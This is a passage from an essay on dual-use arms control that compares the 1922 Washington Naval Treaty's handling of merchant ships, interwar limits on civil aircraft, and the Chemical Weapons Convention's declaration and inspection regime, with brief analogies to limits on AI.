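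The conversions do illustrate another problem, which is that limiting one weapon makes the alternatives more attractive. In the Senate debate of 29 March 1922 (Congressional Record, 1922), Senator Williams read out a magazine article which calculated that under the treaty the United States would lose 4,000 tons of capital ships and gain 135,000 tons of carriers. The comparison was a little unfair, because the carrier figure was an allowance that the navy might not use. The article also estimated that the treaty navy would cost about $50 million a year more than the existing one, but $120 million a year less than the navy the country would otherwise have built.

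Half a century later, the political scientist Hedley Bull drew a similar lesson for nuclear arms talks. He argued that limits on big-gun warships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines, and that limiting only intercontinental missiles might have a similar effect, as Ernest May recounts in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). This is an equally strong objection to any narrow limit, whether or not the technology involved also has civilian uses.

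### What converted ships could do in war

The treaty's leniency towards merchant ships rested on a judgement about their fighting value, which the Second World War tested. The cases below show what a navy got when it converted a civilian ship, how long the work took, and how the result compared with a purpose-built ship. They are not evidence about compliance, because the treaty had expired before the war and Germany had never been a party to it.

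| Ship | Type | Size | Speed | Main armament | Time to convert or build |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rawalpindi* (British) | Liner converted to armed cruiser | 16,700 gross tons | 17 knots | Eight 6-inch guns | Under two months |
| *Scharnhorst* (German) | Battleship | About 32,000 tons | 31 knots | Nine 11-inch guns | About three and a half years |
| *Kormoran* (German) | Cargo ship converted to raider | 8,700 gross tons | About 18 knots | Six 5.9-inch guns, torpedoes | At most 13 months |
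| *Sydney* (Australian) | Light cruiser | About 7,000 tons | 32 knots | Eight 6-inch guns, torpedoes | Just over two years |
| *Junyo* (Japanese) | Liner completed as a carrier | About 24,000 tons | 25 knots | About 50 aircraft | About three years |
| *Shokaku* (Japanese) | Purpose-built carrier | About 26,000 tons | 34 knots | About 70 aircraft | Just over three and a half years |

A merchant ship's gross tonnage measures enclosed volume, at 100 cubic feet to the ton, while a warship's displacement is a weight. The tonnage figures for *Rawalpindi* and *Scharnhorst* therefore do not show that *Rawalpindi* was half the size. The difference in units would also have caused trouble in 1922 if the negotiators had tried to count liners towards a navy's total.

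The Admiralty took over the passenger liner *Rawalpindi* in late August 1939. By October she was patrolling between Scotland and Iceland with eight old 6-inch guns. On 23 November she met the German ships *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau*, which sank her in well under an hour. More than 230 of her crew died. One of her shells hit *Scharnhorst* but did little damage.

*Rawalpindi*'s 6-inch shells could not pierce *Scharnhorst*'s side armour, which was nearly 14 inches thick, and *Scharnhorst* was almost twice as fast, so *Rawalpindi* could neither hurt her nor escape. More armed liners would not have helped, because their guns could not have pierced the armour either. In that respect, no number of merchant ships could substitute for capital ships.

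Armed liners were still useful. They mostly patrolled and escorted convoys, where they faced unarmed ships far more often than battleships. In November 1940 the armed liner *Jervis Bay* fought the German heavy cruiser *Admiral Scheer* in the Atlantic and was sunk, but the delay allowed most of her convoy to scatter and escape. This was cruiser work, and the treaty had not limited the number of cruisers.

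In November 1941 *Kormoran*, a converted German cargo ship, sank the cruiser *Sydney* off Western Australia. *Kormoran* had already sunk or captured eleven merchant ships, and was disguised as a Dutch freighter when *Sydney* came close to check her identity. At a range of roughly a mile, *Kormoran* dropped the disguise and opened fire with guns and torpedoes. All 645 people aboard *Sydney* died. *Kormoran* was too badly damaged to save, so her crew scuttled her.

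Nobody from *Sydney* survived, so the account of the battle depends on German survivors. Searchers found the wrecks in 2008, underwater robots filmed them, and an Australian inquiry accepted the main points of the German account. The case shows that a converted merchant ship could beat a real warship. *Kormoran*'s guns were just under 6 inches in calibre, so Article XIV would have allowed a signatory to stiffen a freighter's decks for them.

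*Kormoran* won because of her disguise. At long range *Sydney* had the advantages of speed, armour and better gunnery control, but she gave them up by coming close because her captain could not tell from far away what kind of ship he was looking at. This problem of distinguishability arose with ships, whose military and civilian versions Vaynman and Volpe rate as easy to tell apart. But limiting warships depends on counting them, and a disguise that works for an hour at sea would not have hidden a battleship from rivals who could watch a shipyard for three years. *Sydney* was also a light cruiser, and the same trick would have been much less dangerous to a ship with a battleship's armour.

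Aircraft carriers are the hardest ships to reconcile with the view that merchant ships could not replace important warships. Japan laid down *Junyo* in March 1939 as the liner *Kashiwara Maru*. The navy paid a large part of the cost in return for a convertible design, with a stronger deck and more height between decks than a liner needed. It took over the unfinished ship early in 1941 and commissioned her as a carrier in May 1942. That October her aircraft fought in the Battle of the Santa Cruz Islands, in which the United States lost the carrier *Hornet*.

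The converted liner *Junyo* could serve as a carrier because a carrier's aircraft do most of the fighting. A liner cannot carry a battleship's guns or armour, but once converted it can launch the same bombers as any other carrier. *Junyo* was still clearly inferior to *Shokaku*. She carried about 50 aircraft against *Shokaku*'s 70 or so, and her top speed was 9 knots lower, which made it harder to keep up with the fleet and to launch heavy aircraft in light winds. The conversion was not quick either, as she took only about six months less than *Shokaku* from keel-laying to commissioning.

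Faster conversions produced weaker ships. The United States Navy acquired a cargo ship in March 1941 and had her in service as the carrier *Long Island* by June, but she could make only about 17 knots and carried some 20 aircraft. Ships like her were valuable for escorting convoys but too slow to keep up with a battle fleet. A good carrier still took three years, even when a navy had merchant hulls to convert.

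*Junyo* also shows the weakness in Article XIV. The subsidy and the special design were the kind of peacetime preparation that worried people in 1922, and Japan used them once the treaty had lapsed. Had the treaty still been in force, Japan could have argued that a tall hangar space was not a preparation for "warlike armaments", since the article was written with guns in mind. In 1934 and 1935, while the naval limits still applied, Japan also laid down two naval auxiliaries to a design that its yards could finish as light carriers, and both fought as carriers in the war.

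Most merchant ships that served in war were used for transport. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1971), the American government began requisitioning ships before the United States entered the Second World War, mostly passenger ships to convert into transports for assault troops. After December 1941 it mobilised the whole merchant fleet. In 1914 the Admiralty had taken over *Mauretania*, the liner that worried American naval officials in 1927, as a cruiser, but it soon gave her back because she was too big and burned too much coal. She later served as a troopship and a hospital ship.

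Transport may have done more to win the war than armed liners did, since an army needs ships to invade across an ocean. Article XI left transport entirely outside the limits, although everyone knew its military value. The naval powers limited the ships that decided fleet battles and left the rest of sea power alone.

### Whether convertibility explains which ships escaped

For the most part, the treaty put tighter limits on the ships that merchant vessels were less able to replace. Capital ships, which no liner could match, had the strictest limits. Cruisers, whose patrol work a liner could partly do, were limited individually but not in total. Supply ships and transports, which merchant ships could replace completely, had no limit.

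The possibility of converting merchant ships does not explain how the treaty treated submarines and carriers. It set no total for submarines, although no merchant ship could do their work, and it did set one for carriers, although merchant hulls could be made into useful carriers. The Americans had also proposed totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the same document that exempted convertible merchant ships, so they evidently did not think armed liners made such totals pointless.

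The negotiators dropped those totals for other reasons. According to a cable in Papers Past, France demanded the right to build 90,000 tons of submarines, as much as the Americans had proposed for themselves, and an American delegate said that this had destroyed any chance of agreement. Britain, which had wanted to abolish submarines altogether, then refused to limit the ships it would use to hunt them. According to the New Zealand delegate's report, also in Papers Past, Britain reasoned that in the First World War it had needed at least 3,000 craft to counter an average of only nine or ten German submarines active near its coast at any one time.

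Many of those 3,000 craft were trawlers, drifters and yachts that the navy had armed, so civilian vessels were an important part of anti-submarine warfare. But the deadlock was caused by a disagreement about how many submarines France needed, not by the existence of these vessels. If anything, they should have made Britain more willing to accept a limit on destroyers, since it could call up fishing boats in an emergency.

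Senator Borah complained during the ratification debate that the great instruments of modern sea warfare remained without limit. In a June 1922 survey preserved by Maritime History of the Great Lakes, American naval intelligence counted 33 French ships totalling 68,000 tons and 24 Italian ships totalling 42,000 tons in programmes for the unlimited classes. It also warned that Japan's large programme would put Japan in a strong position if the next conference again based its ratios on existing strength. The lack of totals therefore gave the powers an incentive to build before they negotiated again.

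Merchant ships caused difficulty when the three largest navies tried to limit cruisers at Geneva in 1927. American experts there pointed to Britain's large, fast liners, which TIME described as ready to become light fighting units once armed. The 6-inch allowance in Article XIV made the dispute worse, because Britain wanted most future cruisers to carry 6-inch guns, which its liners could already take. An American cruiser with 8-inch guns would keep a clear advantage over any liner. The conference failed, but the quarrel over cruiser numbers and guns would have been serious even without the liners.

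This is the best evidence from the naval period that dual use can obstruct a limit. The problem arose where civilian ships came closest to military ones in fighting power and one side had many more civilian ships than the other. Neither condition held for battleships. A negotiator judging whether a civilian technology will undermine a limit therefore has to ask how good the converted version would be, how soon it would be ready, and which country has more to convert.

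The United States, Britain and Japan overcame the difficulty over cruisers in London in 1930, when they agreed on totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They did so while Britain still had its liners and Article XIV of the Washington Treaty still allowed owners to stiffen their decks to carry guns.

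## Aircraft, left unlimited in 1922 because of civilian use

The Washington Conference capped battleships but set no limit on aeroplanes. The American plan of November 1921 proposed a total tonnage for aircraft carriers but, in paragraph 27, no limit on aircraft. A note to that paragraph, in the text printed after the opening addresses in Harding and Hughes, explains that the Americans did not think limits practicable because naval aircraft "may be readily adapted from special types of commercial aircraft". The government that made this argument was also offering to scrap the most warships. People now make much the same argument about AI.

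The same plan called for rules on converting merchant ships but none on converting commercial aeroplanes. The Americans did not explain the difference. The reason may be that converting a liner took structural work, which a treaty could forbid, while a mail aeroplane needed only racks and a release to carry the same weight of bombs as it had of mail.

### The committee on aircraft

The conference gave the question to a committee of experts, whose report appeared in the American magazine Aviation (1922). According to its title, the report covered possible limits on the number, character and use of aircraft.

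The experts could not recommend a limit on numbers. They thought it impossible to restrict in peacetime the number of aeroplanes easily converted for war, according to a dispatch of 29 December in the Taranaki Daily News' *Air Forces* (1921). A cap on military aeroplanes alone would have been easy to write, but a country could have complied and kept airliners as reserve bombers.

The naval powers accepted a similar risk with liners, because a liner was a poor substitute for a battleship. The committee's argument therefore depends on a converted aeroplane being nearly as good as a military one. That was roughly true of bombers in 1921, when many airlines were flying wartime aircraft with new seats. It was much less true of fighters, which needed a speed and rate of climb that no airline would have paid for. The experts could have proposed a cap on fighters alone, although bombers were the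 greater worry.

A treaty could also have limited the size or power of each military aeroplane, as the naval treaty did for battleships, but the experts advised against this too. *Outline Use of Poison Gas*, an American press report of January 1922, correctly predicted that the conference would not restrict the number, size or military characteristics of aeroplanes.

The remaining option was to regulate how aircraft were used, which the experts thought five powers could not settle by themselves. The conference passed the matter to a commission of jurists, due to meet at The Hague in December 1922. According to Acting Secretary of War Wainwright, in *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*, the American army had a draft of rules for aircraft ready by 13 November. The jurists completed a code of air warfare in 1923, but governments never ratified it.

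New Zealand's delegate, Salmond (1922), wrote with regret in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that the treaty restricted the battleship but left its "most formidable enemy", the aircraft, free to grow. This is slightly too gloomy, because the treaty did cap the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. Each carrier held only a few dozen aircraft, so the cap restricted how many a fleet could take to sea, however many its owner had on land. The negotiators could count carriers even though they could not count aircraft. The cap did not apply to aircraft flying from land bases.

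### Chemicals and the ban on using gas

The British made the same point about chemicals. According to a dispatch of 2 December in the New Zealand Herald's *Limiting War Weapons* (1921), much of their objection to submarines also applied to poison gas and bombing aeroplanes, but nations could not abolish the peacetime manufacture of chemicals usable in war. Commercial aeroplanes could also be used in war. Submarines had no peaceful commercial use, and Britain wanted to abolish them. The distinction was fair, although it also obviously served Britain's interests, since German submarines had nearly cut off its supplies.

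*Addressing Chemical Weapons*, a short online history, gives three reasons why the delegates thought a general ban on chemical weapons unrealistic. Many ordinary explosives give off noxious gases, so military authorities would have argued about what the ban covered. Nobody could supervise all chemical research and development. A country that obeyed the ban would be at a serious disadvantage against one that ignored it. Only the second reason has much to do with civilian industry. The history also wrongly claims that the delegates agreed there could be no limitation on chemical warfare.

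In January 1922 the conference's naval committee adopted a resolution, proposed by the American delegate Elihu Root, to outlaw gas as a weapon. It became Article V of a separate treaty on submarines and gas, which Salmond reproduces in full. The five powers agreed not to use asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases in war, or any similar liquids, materials or devices. The article does not restrict factories, stocks or research, so a government could have stockpiled gas shells without breaking it.

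A ban on use avoids the problem of distinguishing a dye factory from a poison gas plant, and soldiers under attack would know at once that an enemy had broken it. But it gives no warning of an attack. Salmond would not predict whether such rules would restrain a state in the "grim necessity of war", and expected only that the world would condemn a violator. The treaty never came into force because France did not ratify it.

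Dual use cannot explain why the conference banned the use of gas in war but not bombing, because civilian production made both gas and aircraft hard to limit. Article V describes gas as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world", and governments did not feel that way about aeroplanes.

### The performance limits on German aircraft

While the delegates in Washington were declaring limits on aircraft impracticable, some of their governments were preparing to impose such limits on Germany. The Treaty of Versailles had forbidden Germany an air force and, for a time, the manufacture of any aircraft. Officers from Britain, France, Italy, Japan and Belgium enforced these terms from Berlin. The manufacturing ban ended on 5 May 1922, according to Vocke's history of German civil aircraft registration, *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (1981).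 From that day Germany could build aircraft that met the Allies' definition of civilian.

The French under-secretary for air, Laurent-Eynac, set out the definition in a statement that appeared in the Evening Post's *German Air Traffic* (1922).

| Feature | Limit for a civilian aircraft |
|---|---|
| Speed | 170 km per hour |
| Ceiling (the greatest height it can reach) | 4,000 metres |
| Load | 600 kg |
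| Fuel | A prescribed maximum |
| Volume of a rigid airship | 30,000 cubic metres |
| Volume of a semi-rigid airship | 25,000 cubic metres |
| Volume of a non-rigid airship | 20,000 cubic metres |

An aeroplane counted as military if it exceeded these limits, could fly without a pilot, or could take military fittings. The Allies required Germany to destroy military aircraft, a principle Britain and France settled in March 1922, according to the Wairarapa Daily Times' *German Manufacture* (1922). Vocke adds that the requirement applied even to aircraft already on the civil register.

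The system's advantage was that an inspector could measure an aeroplane without working out what its owner meant to do with it. Other rules dealt with how quickly a small civilian fleet might grow into an air force. Germany had to declare its aircraft factories, register every machine, pilot and student pilot, and keep no more spare engines and parts than its civil aircraft strictly needed. An Allied Committee of Guarantee supervised all this.

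The Allies did not apply the same test to themselves. In May 1923 Samuel Hoare, the British air minister, told Parliament that a British aircraft entering Germany counted as civil if its makers had designed it only for commercial use and it was not of a military type. A German aircraft had to meet limits on power, ceiling, speed, fuel and load (Hansard, 1923). Britain judged its own aircraft by purpose but wanted measurements from a country it distrusted.

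The distrust had some basis. In 1919 one German airline had 62 aircraft, which the Allies thought far too many for its few routes. Vocke explains that the old machines kept breaking down, but also that the German army, which had no aircraft of its own, borrowed the airlines' machines for courier and reconnaissance flights during political unrest. A Bavarian company also rebuilt a twin-engined wartime aircraft as an eight-seat airliner, with a cabin and wicker chairs. Allied officers saw it on a test flight, destroyed it and closed the company.

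Laurent-Eynac thought Germany could soon build 5,000 to 20,000 commercial aeroplanes. This was far too high as a forecast of civil aviation. The German aircraft register had reached only about number 1,028 by the end of 1926, according to Vocke.

German manufacturers protested that no sharp line yet existed between military and civil aircraft. In the Evening Post's *German Aircraft* (1922), the director of their association argued that limiting power also made flying more dangerous, because an airliner was supposed to cruise on two-thirds of its power and keep the rest for bad weather. He was defending his members' business, but he was right that speed, lift and range improve airliners as well as bombers. The newspaper's correspondent correctly expected more German firms to have their designs built in neutral countries.

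The Allies had promised to review the limits on German aircraft every two years and update them to match technical progress. They let the 1924 review pass, despite a German reminder, and changed very little in 1925, by which time the limits were badly out of date. The naval treaty's 35,000-ton limit avoided this problem because it applied only to warships, so improvements in merchant ships did not bring them closer to it. The aircraft limits were supposed to separate civilian machines from military ones, so as airliners improved, more of them exceeded the limits and counted as military. A compute threshold for AI models has a similar weakness.

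In 1924 the German manufacturer Junkers developed a three-engined airliner, the G 24. To get permission to build it, the company described it as the "G 23" and applied with several combinations of weaker engines. Only the version with three of the more powerful engines could make money, and the Allies had not approved that one. Vocke describes how these aircraft then flew on German routes under Swedish and Swiss registration, owned on paper by a Junkers branch in Malmö and a partner company in Zurich. Dornier, also German, built flying boats in Italy that were more powerful than the rules allowed, and a German airline flew four of them between Danzig and Stockholm with Italian markings.

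The German government worried that the Allies would object. When Junkers publicly gave three of its "Swedish" airliners German names, the transport ministry sharply rebuked the company, and the *Dresden* quietly became the *Diana*. The Allies had reason to suspect the design itself, since Junkers also developed the G 24 into a bomber, the K 30, and sold it to the Soviet Union.

In May 1926, under an agreement reached in Paris, the Allies dropped the performance limits but kept the ban on military aircraft. Vocke attributes the change partly to better relations between France and Germany after the Locarno conference of 1925. Evasion and obsolescence had weakened the limits, but the Allies could have raised them instead of abolishing them, so politics probably mattered a good deal. A few days later the former *Dresden*, now with German markings, opened the air route from Berlin to Paris.

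Germany put the agreement into law that July. The regulations described in *German Holds Control of Air*, a newspaper report apparently from that summer, barred armour, weapon mountings, remotely controlled aircraft and military training for pilots. Factories needed a licence, and modern sporting aeroplanes needed special permission. Apart from this last rule, the restrictions now covered what an owner fitted to an aircraft and did with it, rather than how well it flew.

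These rules did not prevent German rearmament. New civil registrations rose from 177 in 1932 to 510 in 1933, and to 583 in the first three months of 1934. Vocke connects this rise with pilot training and the still secret air force. The civil register had become a cover for rearmament, as the Allies had feared. But by then Hitler's government was ready to defy the treaty, and a speed limit would hardly have stopped it.

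### How much civilian use explains

The German case weakens the claim that nobody could separate civilian aircraft from military ones. Governments could do so by measuring performance, at least for a few years. But Germany had lost a war and could not refuse inspectors, and the Allies were willing to let the limits hurt German airlines. None of the five powers would have accepted a limit of 170 km per hour on its own airliners.

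They also had little wish to limit military aircraft. In June and July 1921, a few months before the conference, American airmen bombed and sank four former German vessels off the coast of Virginia, including the battleship *Ostfriesland*, as Aviation Week (1921) reported. This made aircraft especially attractive to a navy about to lose some of its battleships. Aircraft were also cheap, so limiting them would have saved little money. By contrast, each of the four battleships Britain had been preparing to build would have cost about £10 million, according to Salmond.

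Royse (1928) argued in *Aerial Bombardment* that, as a general rule, states restrict a weapon roughly in inverse proportion to its effectiveness. Early conferences banned dropping projectiles from balloons when balloons were almost useless for bombing. An 1868 declaration banned explosive bullets when no army was using them, and the jurists of 1923 allowed them again for air combat because the First World War had shown their value. The rule fits aircraft well but battleships badly, since most admirals in 1922 still considered the battleship decisive. Royse allows for agreements that put no state at a disadvantage, and a fixed ratio might meet that condition. But the powers could have tried a ratio for aircraft too, so military value does not fully explain the difference either.

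The amount of civilian flying in 1922 explains the decision even less. In November of that year the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (1922), an American government research body, reported that commercial aviation had made "very little headway" in the past year, while military types had improved substantially. A limit would barely have affected the travelling public then. The fear was about what commercial aviation might become and how many bombers a government might order as commercial aircraft.

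The conference also failed to limit the number of submarines, which had no commercial use. This is the clearest sign that dual use was not the only obstacle.

Aircraft eventually came under arms control despite their civilian use. In 1990 the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact agreed to cap combat aircraft in Europe at 6,800 for each alliance. Civilian aviation was by then far larger than in 1921, with airlines carrying about a billion passengers a year, but airliners could not be converted into jet fighters.

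## How the Chemical Weapons Convention regulates dual-use chemicals

The Washington Conference tried to ban only the use of gas in war. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans its 193 members from developing, making, buying, keeping or using chemical weapons, but their factories still produce millions of tonnes of poisonous chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty from The Hague, confirmed in July 2023 that members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared.

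The convention is probably the best evidence that states can ban a weapon whose ingredients are in civilian use everywhere. Its ban covers every toxic chemical, but its declarations and inspections cover only listed chemicals and large plants.

### A ban that depends on purpose

Under a rule known as the general-purpose criterion, Article II of the convention counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

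The convention defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The definition sets no minimum toxicity, so it covers chlorine, ammonia and many pesticides and medicines. All of these count as weapons unless they have a permitted purpose.

The convention permits four groups of purposes. The largest is peaceful work in industry, farming, research and medicine. Another is protection, such as testing gas masks. Armed forces may also use toxic chemicals if they don't use the toxicity as a weapon. For example, an army may use highly poisonous rocket fuel in its missiles because the fuel only drives the missile.

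The last permitted purpose, law enforcement including riot control, shows how much the rule depends on how people use a chemical. Police may fire a tear gas grenade at a crowd, but soldiers may not fire the same grenade into an enemy trench. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025), Fernando Arias, then its head, acknowledged a gap in verification. States must declare which riot control agents they hold but do not have to accept regular inspections of them, so the OPCW cannot verify that only the police use them.

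Governments also disagree about what counts as law enforcement. Article II left open whether police could spray chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl. In 2021 the members made a political decision that such spraying was inconsistent with the convention.

Under the test of type, a chemical must suit the purpose its owner claims. Sarin is chemically related to some insecticides, but no farmer could safely spray it, so a pesticide company with a tank of sarin could not claim it was for agriculture. Under the test of quantity, the owner must have no more than the purpose requires. A defence laboratory that tests gas masks can justify a small amount of nerve agent, but not hundreds of tonnes.

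These two tests matter because nobody can inspect a government's intentions. A government can lie about why it holds a chemical, but it still has to explain the kind and the amount, and outsiders can compare both with what real laboratories and factories need. Article II gives no figure for this comparison like the 35,000-ton limit on battleships, and the right amount of a chemical depends on who has it and why.

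The definition of a chemical weapon also covers munitions specifically designed to release toxic chemicals, even when they are empty. Some ordinary industrial processes unavoidably create traces of a banned agent, so the convention's definition of a weapons plant excludes the factories that use them, provided that the agent makes up no more than 3 percent of the total product and the factory is subject to declaration and inspection.

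A rule about purpose has the advantage of covering new poisons automatically. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny had died of poisoning with epibatidine, a toxin originally from a South American frog. Chemists had made it in laboratories since the 1990s in search of new painkillers. It is not on any of the convention's lists, so a ban based only on those lists would not have covered it. Arias replied in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that any toxic chemical, whatever its origin, becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses its toxicity to kill or harm people.

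### What members have to declare

Inspectors could not check every toxic chemical, so the convention has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that members must declare. Under Article II, the schedules identify chemicals for verification but do not define chemical weapons. The table gives the main yearly amounts that trigger each duty and the inspections the OPCW carried out in 2025.

| Class | Examples | A site must declare above | Inspectors may visit above | Inspections in 2025 |
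|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | The same | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times as much | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Most unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

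Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, blister agents and other poisons with very few peaceful uses. It resembles the naval treaty more than any other part of the convention does, because it sets fixed ceilings. A member may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. It may make them in quantity at only one small facility, where the reaction vessels can hold at most 100 litres each and 500 litres in total. Inspectors can measure the vessels without having to determine their intended use.

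A cap this tight does almost no harm to the civilian economy, because few organisations handle Schedule 1 chemicals. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that Britain licensed 11 organisations to produce, possess or use them for medicine or research in 2025, and only two of those could produce any. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) shows that 24 members worldwide declared plans for Schedule 1 facilities in 2026.

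Schedule 2 chemicals have fairly limited commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is easily converted into mustard gas. Sites must declare how much of a Schedule 2 chemical they produce, process or consume, so the OPCW can track it through a factory. For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in very large quantities, sites declare only production. Governments report imports and exports of both.

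The last class in the table is based on what a plant could make. A factory that produces organophosphorus insecticides has much of the equipment and expertise that a nerve agent plant would need. Sarin and VX both contain phosphorus, and mustard gas contains sulphur, which is why the declaration threshold falls to 30 tonnes for chemicals with these elements or fluorine. The convention exempts sites that make only explosives or only hydrocarbons, and therefore most oil refineries.

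The naval treaty had no register of shipyards that could build a cruiser, and hardly needed one, because a cruiser under construction was visible for years. A chemical plant, by contrast, may be able to switch products in weeks inside the same building.

### Phosgene and chlorine

Schedule 3 of the convention lists phosgene, which caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War. Manufacturers now use it to make polyurethane foam and polycarbonate, the clear plastic in safety glasses.

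Suppose a factory makes 50,000 tonnes of phosgene a year and turns all of it into plastics on the same site. The phosgene is not a weapon under the convention, because its purpose is peaceful and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The factory must still report its past production each spring and its plans each autumn, because it makes more than 30 tonnes a year. Inspectors may also visit, since it makes more than 200 tonnes.

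The factory only has to report its output as a range, here 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes. Neither a competitor nor an inspector can learn much from a range that wide. If the owner diverted a tenth of a percent of the output, or 50 tonnes, neither the declaration nor a short visit would be likely to reveal it. Nuclear inspectors try to account for enriched uranium by the kilogram, but nobody attempts this for phosgene. The highest range in the declarations starts at 100,000 tonnes, which is more phosgene than all the armies of the First World War are thought to have made.

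The 50 tonnes would still be illegal as soon as the owner intended to use them in shells. Inspectors would have a better chance of noticing what a weapons programme needs besides phosgene, such as a line for filling munitions or an unexplained store of cylinders.

Chlorine, the gas that Germany released at Ypres in April 1915, is not on any of the Convention's schedules. Industry makes tens of millions of tonnes of it a year for plastics, paper and clean drinking water. Because chlorine contains no carbon, it also falls outside the declaration rules for organic chemicals, so even the largest chlorine plant does not have to declare its output. If declarations were required, they would have covered a huge number of sites, and the OPCW would have learned almost nothing about weapons from them.

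Only the general-purpose criterion covers chlorine, and the tests of type and quantity help much less than they do with sarin. A waterworks has good reason to keep dozens of cylinders, and any one of them could be used as a crude weapon. Their location might indicate their purpose, since an air force would struggle to explain keeping them beside its helicopters. Otherwise the purpose may become clear only when somebody uses the gas, as in a 2016 attack in Syria that OPCW investigators attributed in January 2026 to the former government's air force.

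These examples suggest that the convention checks chemicals most closely when they have the fewest civilian uses. It limits the quantity of sarin and requires close inspection, requires only rough declarations and occasional visits for phosgene, and applies none of these measures to chlorine. The naval treaty followed a similar pattern with battleships, cruisers and supply ships, but it left supply ships out altogether, whereas the convention still bans chlorine as a weapon.

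### Routine inspections

The system starts with declarations, which each government compiles from its companies' figures and sends to the OPCW within 90 days of the end of the year. The British authority deals with about 350 organisations. Ninety members declared relevant activities for 2024, though 21 of them missed the deadline.

The OPCW then selects Schedule 2 sites for inspection largely by the risk they pose, and Schedule 3 sites and other facilities partly at random. A Schedule 2 site gets at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection that may last 96 hours. The other two kinds get at least 120 hours' notice of an inspection that normally lasts no more than 24 hours.

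At the plant, the managers brief the inspectors and show them round. The inspectors check the equipment, and any records they can access, against the declaration. They also look for signs of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals. They can take samples but seldom do. The OPCW planned only six inspections with sampling in 2025.

Five days' notice gives a plant time to clean much of its equipment. It is harder to remove special ventilation or waste treatment for nerve agents, or to hide what the staff remember, so an inspection still has some value. But inspectors who take samples test a declaration much more rigorously than those who only get a guided tour.

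For years the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections annually. It reduced the number during the COVID-19 pandemic and planned 200 a year for 2024 and 2025, including 130 a year at plants making chemicals not listed in the convention's schedules. It completed all 200 inspections in 2025, across 39 countries. In its budget decision, the OPCW (2025) set the total at 210 for 2026 and 241 for 2027, and allotted about 40 percent of its €83 million budget for 2026 to verification.

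At the budget debate, India's *Agenda Item 13* (2025) described 241 as a return to the earlier level and asked the OPCW to make sure it happened. Even the smaller number is in doubt, because Arias warned in March 2026 that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent the OPCW from completing that year's plan.

Britain had about 70 plants in the unscheduled class at any time between 2021 and 2025, and inspectors made 16 visits to them over that period. At that rate, they would visit each plant about once every 22 years. A company planning to cheat for a year or two would probably not meet an inspector, although it could not be sure. The inspections are better for checking whether governments take their declarations seriously than for catching one bad factory.

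### How the chemical industry shaped the rules

Chemical companies had more to fear from inspectors than shipbuilders did in 1922. An inspector who sees the temperature and pressure in a reactor, or the order in which workers add ingredients, may learn a process that took years of research to develop. That inspector might come from a country with a rival company.

The chemical industry's main associations decided to help write the treaty rather than fight it. Iraq had made chemical weapons in the 1980s partly with ingredients and equipment from Western companies, which was terrible publicity for the industry. The American, European and Japanese associations advised the negotiators in Geneva, and in September 1989 the Australian government brought officials and company representatives from more than 60 countries together in Canberra. Governments also ran trial inspections at working plants,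 which let companies show where a draft rule would expose a trade secret or stop production.

The final text reflects many of the industry's concerns. Sites report production in ranges. Inspections have short time limits to reduce disruption, and a country can receive no more than 20 a year at its Schedule 3 and unscheduled sites combined, or three plus 5 percent of its declared sites, whichever is lower. At an unscheduled plant, inspectors see the records only if the host country agrees that this would help. The negotiators also postponed inspections of unscheduled plants until the fourth year of the treaty, and British plants received none until 2003.

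The most important protection is managed access, which lets the inspected side control what inspectors see as long as the inspectors can still do their job. Staff may remove confidential papers, cover equipment and switch off displays. They may also limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals. If they refuse to show something, they must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

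The OPCW built the limit on sample analysis into its instruments. Its inspectors can run their software in a "blinded" mode, which compares a sample with a library of relevant chemicals and reports only the matches. The inspectors learn whether the sample contains sarin without learning the recipe for the company's new pesticide. This is a working example of what Daley calls filterability, but it depends on knowing which molecules to look for. The software could miss a new nerve agent that nobody had added to the library.

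The OPCW also has to protect secrets after its inspectors leave, so it has a confidentiality policy and a commission to deal with disputes over breaches. *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) reports that the OPCW's deputy head told the meeting that the policy is essential because verification is so intrusive.

Companies had a commercial reason to want their governments to join the treaty. From 2000, it barred members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that had not joined. Before the US Senate voted on the treaty in 1997, American chemical manufacturers estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the Senate rejected it. The industry has remained supportive. In *Statement René van Sloten on behalf of Marco Mensink*, van Sloten (2018), speaking for associations that represent over 90 percent of global chemical sales,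 called the industry's support "unwavering".

Clever drafting explains only part of this. The ban also took no important product from the companies, since civilians do not buy nerve gas. Governments gave up a weapon that many of them had come to see as of limited use, and they kept the industry that could make it. A treaty that required companies to stop making phosgene would have been received very differently.

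### Challenge inspections

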